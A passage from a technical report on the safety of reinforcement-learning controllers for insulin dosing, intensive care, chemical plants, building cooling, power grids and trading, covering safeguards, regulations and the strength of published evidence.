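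Low glucose can do harm within minutes to hours, whereas most of the damage from high glucose builds up over years. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, note that a severe low can kill within six hours. Their reward uses a common risk index, which for a glucose level g in mg/dL is

risk(g) = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381))².

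The index is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and reaches 22.5 at both 50 and 250 mg/dL. A fall of 62 mg/dL from the zero point therefore counts as much as a rise of 138.

The index depends only on the current glucose level, so it misses the risk of ketoacidosis when the body has gone too long without insulin.

### Caps, active insulin and suspension

Pumps that ask the user about meals typically calculate a dose like this:

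dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity − active insulin.

Huang and colleagues estimate the carbohydrate ratio as 500 divided by the patient's total daily insulin, and the sensitivity as 1,800 divided by the same total. Someone who uses 50 units a day then needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and one for every 36 mg/dL above target. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, at a glucose level of 212 mg/dL and a target of 140, the dose is 6 + 2 = 8 units. If 1.25 units from earlier doses are still active, the pump gives 6.75 units.

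Clinicians call the insulin still active in the body from earlier doses "insulin on board". Dose calculators have been in use since 2003 and typically account for it, according to *LSTMs and Deep Residual Networks for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations*.

A cap on each dose catches large errors. If the user types 600 grams instead of 60, the formula gives about 61 units, and a cap of 10 units blocks most of it. But three separate 8-unit doses within an hour would all pass the cap. A limit on active insulin prevents this. With a limit of 12 units, the second dose could be only a little over 4. The 10-unit and 12-unit limits are invented, and a doctor would set the real ones for the patient. The limit on active insulin depends on an estimate, which will be wrong if a blocked tube has kept some of the insulin out of the body.

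Automatic suspension pauses insulin when glucose is low or predicted to be low soon. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a controller that does this in the Omnipod 5 pump. The controller recalculates delivery every five minutes, aiming for a glucose target that the user sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it gives no more than the basal dose programmed in advance. This is a sensible fallback for a process with no lasting safe state, because the basal dose holds off ketones and is unlikely to cause a sudden low.

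In an early trial of the same controller, a more cautious, higher glucose target reduced time with low glucose but increased time with high glucose. Eighteen adolescents and adults spent about three days at each of several targets. When the target rose from 130 to 150 mg/dL, the median time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, or about ten minutes a day. Average time above 180 mg/dL rose from 23.4% to 35.7%, or nearly three hours a day. The higher target may suit someone prone to severe lows, but it would be a poor default.

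### What US rules require

The US requirements for these controllers are in section 862.1356 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added. FDA wrote them after reviewing Tandem's Control-IQ controller in 2019. It put such devices in class II, so a later manufacturer can win clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, as long as the product also meets a list of "special controls". Under these, the manufacturer must:

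- supply clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic use, and collect more after launch if FDA thinks it necessary for spotting rare harms
- show in a study that the intended users can operate the device safely
- specify how well connected sensors and pumps must perform, and normally use only types that FDA has cleared for this purpose
- keep treatment safe when devices lose contact and when they reconnect
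- demonstrate that every hazard has an adequate control, and that each control works in the final design
- store commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections so that investigators can audit them
- train users, warn against use in children unless evidence supports it, and report the severe lows and ketoacidosis seen in the trial.

The regulation sets no maximum dose and no limit on the rate of severe hypoglycemia. Many of its clauses instead require whatever is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". It does not distinguish between a learned policy and a fixed formula, so a reinforcement learning controller would have to meet the same requirements.

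The main Omnipod 5 trial was too small to show that the pump met the limit of 10 severe lows per 100 patient-years used as an example earlier. It followed 240 people for 13 weeks, or about 60 patient-years, and recorded three severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis. Those are rates of 5 and 1.7 per 100 patient-years, close to what Karges and colleagues found among young people with automated pumps. The trial's investigators attributed none of the lows to the device. Even so, three lows in 60 patient-years are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per 100. The FDA also judged the trial too small to compare rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis, and said it would order a follow-up study.

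Too little insulin caused problems more often than too much. During the trial, glucose reached 300 mg/dL or more with raised ketones in 18 episodes, 13 of them in children.

### The Virginia trials

Commercial automated pumps use conventional control methods, as Huang and colleagues point out. Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) are testing whether reinforcement learning can improve one part of such a controller.

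Their system, AIDANET, connects a phone app, a glucose sensor and a pump, and doses insulin without the user having to announce meals. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that in a pilot with six adults, a version of AIDANET kept glucose in range 67.7% of the time without meal announcements. One component, the bolus priming system, automatically gives extra insulin for meals. The original version of this component uses the last 30 minutes of data. The version trained by reinforcement learning uses patterns from the last three days, according to the trial record copied by Syfrah (2024).

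UVA (2025) announced a first trial with 16 adults, who would use the ordinary system at home for a week and then try both versions at a supervised site. They would use each version for 18 hours, from 6 p.m. to noon, to include dinner and breakfast, and half would start with the new one. The main measure would be time in range during the sessions. Participants would then use the new version at home for a week while staff monitored them remotely.

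The trial also had safeguards outside the software. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists the entry rules. Each participant needed a companion who knew the emergency procedures and lived with them or within about 30 minutes. The researchers excluded anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had had ketoacidosis or an episode of low blood sugar with a seizure or loss of consciousness.

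The trial was due to end in July 2025, but searches found no published results. Any results will provide little evidence about severe lows, because sixteen people using the new component at home for a week add up to only 0.3 patient-years. A controller that caused severe lows at ten times the tolerable rate would still have about a 74% chance of causing none in that time. The entry rules also excluded the people at highest risk.

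*Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, a registry record from April 2026, describes a second, larger trial in which 50 adults are to spend two weeks on their own automated pumps, two weeks on AIDANET and four weeks on AIDANET with an AI component. According to Tundra Space, the component learns meal patterns, but the record does not specify whether it was trained with reinforcement learning. The trial is due to finish in April 2027.

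The Virginia approach limits the damage the learned part can do, because the team has already tested the rest of the controller in people. It probably also limits how much the learned part can improve performance.

### A learned policy with a safety limiter

Huang and colleagues give the learned policy much more to do. In their 2026 design, a policy trained with PPO proposes every dose, using past glucose readings and doses and no information about meals. A second neural network learns to predict the patient's glucose from the same data. Once its typical error drops below 15 mg/dL, the safeguards switch on:

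1. The system simulates 30 possible futures, each six steps or 30 minutes long.
2. It discards any in which predicted glucose falls below 54 mg/dL. (Elsewhere the paper gives the cut-offs as 70 and 250.)
3. It takes the first dose of the remaining future with the highest reward.
4. If none remains, a safety controller multiplies the policy's dose by a correction factor.

With g for the present glucose and g′ for the reading before it, the factor is

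k × (g / 112.5) × (g / g′)².

The factor k is 0.6 from midnight to 3 a.m. and 0.8 from 8 to 11 p.m., to prevent low glucose at night. Below 54 mg/dL, the controller gives no insulin. If glucose falls from 95 to 90 mg/dL at 1 a.m., the patient gets 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43 of the proposed dose.

The team trained a separate policy for each of ten adults and ten children in a simulator, running each policy for 400,000 steps, or nearly four simulated years. They compared the policies with a standard insulin formula that received the carbohydrate content of each meal 20 minutes in advance. In adults, the new design kept glucose in range 72.5% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the formula and 70.0% for PPO alone. But glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.52% of the time (about 22 minutes a day) with the new design, compared with 0.86% (about 12 minutes) with the formula. The formula did clearly better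 in children, which Huang and colleagues attribute to children's faster-changing metabolism and a shortage of data on them.

It is worrying that the limiter's forecast covers only 30 minutes of the four hours or so that a dose acts, and that its correction factor does not account for active insulin. The maximum dose is also very high. The policy can command 5 units a minute, which over a five-minute step would deliver half the daily insulin of the patient in the example above. An insulin-on-board limit and a lower cap would be simple to add, and neither needs a forecast.

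| | Omnipod 5 | First Virginia trial | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of reinforcement learning | none | automatic doses for meals | every dose |
| Main safeguards | suspension; basal dose as a ceiling without sensor data | established controller; supervised stay; remote monitoring | 30-minute forecast; correction factor |
| Tested on | 240 people for 13 weeks | 16 people planned, results not published | 20 simulated patients |

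### Why intensive care systems advise

An insulin pump's designer can see the effect of a dose within hours. In intensive care, the most important outcome is often survival, which is known only later. A doctor who reconsiders a patient's drugs every four hours for three days makes 18 decisions before learning whether the patient survives. The records don't show which of those decisions affected the outcome, or whether any did.

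They are also confounded, meaning that something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival, and 20% of moderately ill patients and 60% of severely ill patients die with or without it. Doctors give it early to 20 of 100 moderately ill patients and 80 of 100 severely ill patients. Among the patients who received it early, 52% die, compared with 28% of the others, so the drug appears harmful. A learner can correct for this if the records capture how ill each patient was, but not if doctors judged severity partly from things nobody wrote down.

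The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, made this kind of system famous. They trained it on intensive care records to choose doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it would have recommended. That was encouraging, but doctors might have agreed with the policy more often when patients were easier to treat. Gottesman and colleagues described the weaknesses of such estimates the same year.

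A system with this kind of evidence is best suited to advising doctors. The doctor may know something the software does not, such as that a surgeon has just drained the source of an infection. Doctors usually have time to read a recommendation, and if the system makes none, ordinary care continues. Their review is still an imperfect safeguard because people tend to trust automated recommendations too much (automation bias).

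### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually start with the drug norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock study (OVISS; Kalimouttou et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time to add it. The study covered more than 14,000 patients.

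*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy favoured starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors had waited until 0.37. Following the policy would have reduced the odds of death by an estimated 19% (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30% of patients die under ordinary care, that reduction would lower mortality to about 26%.

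Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, use OVISS to show clinicians how to read such studies. They praise its validation on three separate datasets and its many sensitivity analyses. They also find several reasons for caution:

- **Reward.** Death cost 20 points and each reduction in norepinephrine earned 1. Small rewards can add up, so a patient whose dose fell 21 times before death would, without discounting, score better than zero.
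- **State.** The policy saw 14 current measurements, without trends or earlier treatment. Two patients with the same readings look identical to it even if one is recovering and the other getting worse.
- **Comparison.** The simple rules that OVISS compared with the policy started vasopressin late, for example 12 hours after shock began. Murray and colleagues suggest six hours as a fairer test.
- **Confounding.** The study did not capture the choice of antibiotics or control of the infection's source. An unrecorded factor associated with both vasopressin and death by 46% each could explain the whole benefit.

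The size of the estimated benefit is a reason for caution. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was only about 5% lower, and the data were compatible with no benefit. Those trials did not test the learned timing, so they don't refute OVISS, but they make a large effect less likely.

OVISS never used its policy to treat patients. A randomised trial called VASSPR addresses the underlying medical question of when to start vasopressin. Its protocol, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, has hospitals switch between starting vasopressin when the total dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and starting it at 0.4. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support earlier treatment, but it won't show that a learned policy is better than a fixed threshold, and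 a fixed threshold is much easier to check.

### GLUCOSE: insulin after heart surgery

Glucose often rises after heart surgery, even in patients without diabetes. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) built GLUCOSE, a system that recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day. They trained it on records of 5,228 patients and tested it on 920 from the same hospital and 649 from other hospitals.

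The training method lowers the estimated value of doses that are rare in the records, to keep the policy near what doctors have tried. It also estimates the range of possible results for each dose, not only the average. A designer could use these estimates to add a CVaR limit on low glucose, but the estimates alone do not impose one.

| Estimated reward | GLUCOSE | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.00 | −1.29 |
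| Other hospitals | −0.63 | −1.02 |

The figures for GLUCOSE come from fitted Q-evaluation, which at first gave misleading results in Rhee's stroke study. Desman and colleagues also trained 200 models and picked the one that did best on the 920 test patients, so the first row is probably too favourable. The second row is a better guide and shows a 70% smaller advantage, but it excludes 4,838 patients from the other hospitals whose records did not give exact drug doses.

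Patients spent the most time in range when the doses they received matched the recommendations. As with the AI Clinician, this could mean that the advice was good or that doses for stable patients are easy to agree on. The largest disagreements were around 140 mg/dL, where doctors at the first hospital gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8.

The researchers then asked two endocrinologists to choose doses for 20 patients, knowing everything that happened afterwards. For the ten patients from the first hospital, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.9 units on average, and the treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97. For the ten from other hospitals, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. Two other specialists, who did not know where the doses came from, rated GLUCOSE's doses at least as safe as those of experienced intensive care doctors. These comparisons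 rely on expert opinion, since no patient received GLUCOSE's doses. Desman and colleagues propose running the system silently alongside current practice, followed by a clinical trial.

Another insulin system has progressed further, to a trial in 16 hospital patients, though outside intensive care. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports that their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), with no severe hypoglycemia. The trial had no comparison group, so ordinary hospital care might have produced some or all of the improvement.

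### Ranking safeguards and limiting later changes

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, tells manufacturers to consider risk controls in this order:

1. Make the design inherently safe.
2. Add protective measures to the device or its manufacture.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

A pump whose reservoir is too small to hold a fatal dose would be an example of inherently safe design. Dose caps and automatic suspension are protective measures. The Omnipod 5's warning about hydroxyurea is safety information, and it works only if patients and doctors remember it. The drug can make the sensor read too high, which can cause the controller to give too much insulin.

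The order matters for advisory systems too. A manufacturer should not rely on a label telling doctors to check each recommendation if the software could refuse to recommend an extreme dose. Constrained training is harder to place in the order because it makes dangerous doses less common, but a neural network that can still command one is hardly inherently safe. The standard also requires manufacturers to check whether a safeguard creates new hazards, as suspending insulin can, but leaves them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

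Approval applies to the controller that the manufacturer tested, which is a problem for a policy that keeps learning. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to FDA. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

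A plan could allow a pump's meal component to be retrained every few months on new data if it passed fixed tests and kept the same limit on active insulin. The plan could not cover unrestricted learning on the patient, because nobody could describe or test the resulting policies beforehand. The Virginia component suggests a way to personalise treatment with less retraining, because a policy that takes three days of a patient's data as input can adjust to that patient's habits while the tested neural network stays unchanged.

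## Industrial control: plants, cooling and power

Engineers assume that a chemical plant's controller will sometimes fail, so to prevent accidents they add protective layers that work without it. A learned controller can therefore take over ordinary control while these layers stay in place, which is much harder to arrange for an insulin pump.

### How a plant protects itself

In the cooled reactor, the layers could be as follows. All the temperatures are invented.

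1. The basic control system adjusts the initiator and coolant to hold the tank near 351 K. In a large plant it runs on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of computers that also shows operators the state of the process.
2. An alarm at 360 K calls an operator, who can change the settings by hand.
3. An interlock at 362 K shuts off the initiator and starts full cooling, whatever the controller commands. An interlock is an automatic rule, here with its own thermometer, electronics and valves.
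4. A relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high and vents the tank's contents to a safe place. It is mechanical, so no software fault can keep it shut.

Each layer causes greater losses when used than the one before. An operator's correction may cause none, an interlock ruins the batch, and after a relief valve opens, the plant has to clean and refill a tank.

Two international standards set reliability levels for the automatic layers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, including emergency shutdown systems. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Both use four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a higher level means a more reliable safety function.

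| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more than once a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve. If an interlock's thermometer fails one time in 200, its electronics one time in 5,000 and its valve one time in 100, the interlock fails about 1.5% of the time. This puts the interlock at SIL 1, although the electronics alone would reach SIL 3.

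### What a learned controller does to the accident rate

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often an accident gets past every protective layer. It multiplies the rate of demands (occasions when the layers have to act) by each layer's chance of failing.

Take a slower reactor than the one in the running case, with an alarm and a relief valve but no interlock. The temperature passes 360 K once in ten years, the operator fails to correct it one time in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The accident rate is

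0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years.

Suppose a learned controller replaces the old one and earns more reward by running hotter. If the temperature varies around its target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 K, a target of 351.2 K gives about one half-hourly reading above 360 K in ten years. Raising the target by 1.1 K gives about one a year. The plant would also make about 4% more polymer, based on the earlier figure of 4% more production per kelvin.

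| | Old controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 1 in 10 years | 1 a year |
| Operator fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Accidents | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years |

Accidents become ten times as frequent, even though the protective layers have not changed. If each accident has a 1 in 10 chance of killing the most exposed neighbour, that neighbour's annual risk of death rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, HSE's upper limit for the public. Adding an interlock that fails at most one time in ten would restore the old accident rate.

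A safety case that lists only the layers would not show this change. The designer has to estimate the demand rate under the new controller and then measure it in use. Time spent within a few degrees of the alarm would also be a natural quantity to limit in constrained training.

A learned controller may also place fewer demands on the safety system if it holds the process steadier, but IEC 61511 lets designers claim little credit for this. They may not assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they build it to the standard's requirements for safety systems.

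The alarm's assumed one-in-ten chance of failure is valid only if the operator has time to respond. In the earlier runaway example, the operator needed 21 minutes and had 20, so that reactor would need an interlock instead of the alarm.

### Why the layers must be independent

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller and the alarm share a thermometer, and half of all demands happen because it reads too low. In those cases the alarm stays silent. The accident rate becomes

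0.05 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00055 per year,

or about one in 1,800 years instead of one in 10,000.

Learned controllers can create such links in less obvious ways. If the training simulator includes the interlock, the policy may learn to run the tank hot and rely on the interlock to prevent overheating, unless each trip reduces its reward. A controller that sets off more alarms can also make operators slower to respond. And if the controller's software can write to the computer that stores the alarm settings, one bad command could both create a demand and disable the alarm that should respond to it.

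In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The risks they name include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. An interlock with its own sensor and valve, which the policy cannot change, protects against both.

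### Can a learned component be a safety layer?

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, distinguishes three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and to help design safety functions. A learned controller protected by ordinary interlocks is the second use, which is by far the easiest to justify.

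Existing standards offer little help with the first use. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. Part of the difficulty is that engineers normally check safety software against a specification, but data determine much of what a learned function does. Training on common events can also make a model worse at handling rare but critical ones. If the model keeps learning in use, its behaviour drifts from what engineers tested.

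Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue against applying the SIL system to machine learning at all. The standards use a system's SIL to choose which measures engineers must take against software faults, and they argue that this can hardly work for learned software. They propose using assurance cases instead. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough. It can fit an unusual system better than a fixed list of measures, but its quality depends on whoever reviews it.

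The third edition of IEC 61508, planned for September 2026, addresses AI for the first time. Its draft scope, published by the British standards body BSI, sorts software into technology classes. Class I is software that engineers can develop and check with existing methods. The standard covers class II software only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The part of that document that gives examples of application was still a committee draft in April 2026. A neural network policy would probably be class II at best, so for now a plant should claim no risk reduction from it.

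### Cooling data centres and buildings

The best-known industrial test of learned control took place in Google's data centres. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, July 2016) reported results from a system that recommended settings to human operators. The operators found the recommendations useful but too much work to carry out, so Google let the next version act directly.

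*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system in which neural networks predict, every five minutes, how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits that the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and a violation automatically switches the system to a neutral state. The handover is gradual because a sudden change of settings could itself cause problems.

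The designers kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. This was measured against past performance, so other changes at the sites could have contributed. It is also uncertain whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) omits it because there is no public primary source, although the team behind a later project called their own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to it.

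That later project has better evidence. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month tests of a controller at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing rule-based one, and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

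It had two kinds of constraint. The 59 limits on its own commands, such as the permitted range for a chiller's temperature, could never fail, because the program did not generate any action that broke them. The 24 limits on measurements, such as the temperature of the water supply, depended on predictions. Ten neural networks predicted the result of each candidate action, and the controller rejected the action if

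average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions > limit.

Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.6 °F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 °F. The controller adds the two, gets 45.2 °F, and rejects the action. Adding the standard deviation makes the controller more cautious where the networks disagree, but doesn't protect against an error that all ten share. About 5% of the time, the controller explored by choosing a promising but uncertain action from those that had passed both checks.

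Luo and colleagues tolerated a small amount of violation of the measured limits, but found it very hard to get people to assign a penalty to it. Facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old rule-based controller also broke them, and the team had to relax them. Constraints therefore need testing against the existing controller's records before anyone treats a violation as a sign of danger.

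Staff and the building's own system could override the controller. An operator had to flip a switch before the building would accept the controller's commands, and the building's system could alter any command before it reached the equipment. Control went back to the old rules if the controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no valid action. Staff at either company could switch it off, but after a manual shutdown only Trane, the building-management company, could switch it back on. Simple rules, rather than the neural networks, set how many chillers ran, because each change committed the plant for two hours and the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes.

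The controller learned to compensate for a difference between two thermometers, which shows why the choice of sensor matters. The 45 °F limit applied to the main thermometer on the supply pipe, but a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 °F. This was correct if the main thermometer was accurate, but if it had been reading too low, the setting would have kept the water above the true limit.

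### Chemical and gas plants

The best documented plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. The company and its supplier, Yokogawa, replaced this manual control with a reinforcement learning policy.

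Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how the company introduced the policy in stages. The team trained it in a simulator built from plant data, and trained it further if engineers could not explain its behaviour. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy controlled the valves directly only after that period. The ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The policy had to stay within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remained active.

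The first direct test ran for 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no product that missed its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the policy had been formally adopted after nearly a year of testing, and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years.

Operators could stop the policy at any time. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls that several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who feel they need permission will take longer to stop the policy than the written procedure suggests. A plant should tell its operators in advance that they will never have to justify stopping it.

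Four years of operation is strong evidence that the policy can do the job but weak evidence about rare accidents, because by the rule of three, four years without an accident rules out only rates above about 0.75 a year. The policy may also have changed during that time. In 2023, Yokogawa stressed that the same model could stay in use after maintenance work altered the plant, but the company's later case study describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The case for the column's safety therefore rests mainly on its alarms and interlocks.

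Yokogawa (2025) announced a more recent project with a larger task, in which several learned agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a liquid called amine to strip unwanted gases from natural gas. The companies trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and power use by about 5%, but the detailed evaluation was still under way.

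| | Google data centres | Two building sites | ENEOS column | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators could | leave AI control at any time | switch it off; Trane had to restart it | stop it and return to ordinary control | not announced |
| Policy could not change | local limits and checks | building's checks, number of chillers | rule-based limits, alarms, interlocks | existing safety functions |
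| Reported period | nine months | three months each | over four years | first results only |
| Result | about 30% better cooling efficiency | 9% and 13% less energy | 40% less steam than manual control | 10–15% less steam and amine |

All four controllers had something to fall back on. All four results also come from companies that built or sold the systems.

### Power grids

Electricity grids are a harder case because operators cannot simply stop a grid while they work out what went wrong. If one line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may then fail too.

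Work on power grids so far is largely in simulation. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test tasks built with the grid operators National Grid ESO (Britain), RTE (France) and 50Hertz (Germany), found that existing methods struggle with the grid's hard physical limits. In Malik's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a learned policy proposes an action, such as rerouting power around a congested line, and a shield simulates the result and blocks the action if it looks unsafe. Malik tested the design with forced line failures and on a large grid that the policy had not trained on. He argues that separating the policy from the shield improves safety more than a more elaborate reward does. He still describes real deployment as limited by strict safety requirements, rare disturbances and unfamiliar grid layouts.

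The shield uses no learning, so engineers can inspect it. But it cannot replace the relays that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second.

### The case for model predictive control

Most plants that need more than a PI controller already have an alternative to reinforcement learning in model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the process to plan ahead at every step. In the reactor, MPC could compare plans for the coolant setting over the next five hours, discard any that take the predicted temperature above 358 K, and pick the best of the rest. It would then carry out only the first half-hour of that plan, measure the temperature and plan again.

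The limit is part of the calculation, so an engineer can change it from 358 K to 356 K and the next plan will respect it. A policy trained under a constraint usually needs retraining when the limit changes. Constrained training also tends to limit violations only on average. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) consider this insufficient for most engineering systems. They add that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee that a process settles at its target.

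MPC also has a long record. Durkin and colleagues call it the prevailing method in industry for difficult processes, and cite a polyethylene producer that used it with real-time optimisation to cut the time it took to switch between products by 25% to 50%. They also cite a simulated comparison on the same kind of task, in which reinforcement learning only matched a well-tuned MPC controller, so a plant manager would need some other reason to replace MPC.

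Reinforcement learning has some advantages over model predictive control (MPC). MPC needs a good model, and Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly to avoid creating and maintaining a detailed model of every building. MPC can also be too slow when the process is highly nonlinear or involves many on-off choices, because it has to solve a new planning problem at each step. With a learned policy, most of that computation is done during training. In one simulated bioprocess that Bloor and colleagues describe, a learned policy outperformed MPC because it coped better with uncertainty and errors in the model.

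MPC's guarantee, like a shield's, is only as good as its model, so the plant needs its interlocks under either method.

The two methods also combine well. Bloor and colleagues describe a design where a learned policy sets an economic schedule, such as producing more when electricity is cheap, and MPC carries it out within the safety limits. The policy can still make expensive mistakes, but a dangerous action would reach the plant only if both the MPC layer and the interlocks failed to stop it. In another design, learning updates the MPC model as a catalyst wears out.

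Replacing a conventional controller that already works well adds risk for little gain. ENEOS chose its distillation column on that principle. The plant's conventional systems had failed to automate the two valves, and the company kept those systems on the loops they already handled.

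## Financial control: trading and hedging

A trading firm can stop sending orders immediately, but it still owns whatever it has bought. Prices keep moving, so it can lose more money after the stop than before it. A cooled reactor with its initiator shut off is much safer than a firm in this state.

Finance is easier to make safe than medicine or industry in one respect, because the harm to the firm is money, which a designer can compare directly with the profit and limit in advance. If a firm may hold at most £10 million of shares, a 20% fall in their price costs it at most £2 million, whatever the policy does. The limit is weaker for a short position, in which the firm sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later. A £10 million short position loses £10 million if the price doubles, and it can lose more because the price has no upper limit.

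To set the limit, the firm has to estimate how far prices can move, and extreme moves are much more common than a bell curve predicts. If daily changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of more than 5% would happen about once in 14,000 years. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by more than 5% on several days in March 2020.

### Learning to execute and to hedge

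The two main uses of reinforcement learning in trading are execution and hedging. Execution means splitting a large parent order, such as an order to sell shares, into small child orders and choosing when to send each one and at what price. Hedging means taking one position to offset the risk of another.

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on or before a later date. Suppose a bank has sold call options that currently gain and lose value like 50,000 shares. It holds 50,000 shares, so gains on the shares cancel losses on the options, and vice versa. If the share price rises from £100 to £110, the options might start to behave like 70,000 shares, and the bank has to buy 20,000 more to stay hedged. If someone has switched off the hedging program, each further £1 rise costs the bank at least £20,000. Switching off a hedging program is therefore not safe for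 long unless a person or a simpler program takes over.

In deep hedging, a neural network chooses the hedge and is scored during training on the profit or loss at the end of many simulated price paths. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) explains that a hedge usually cannot cancel every loss, because a price has more possible moves between two trading dates than there are instruments to trade. The trading desk therefore has to choose how to balance trading costs against the remaining risk.

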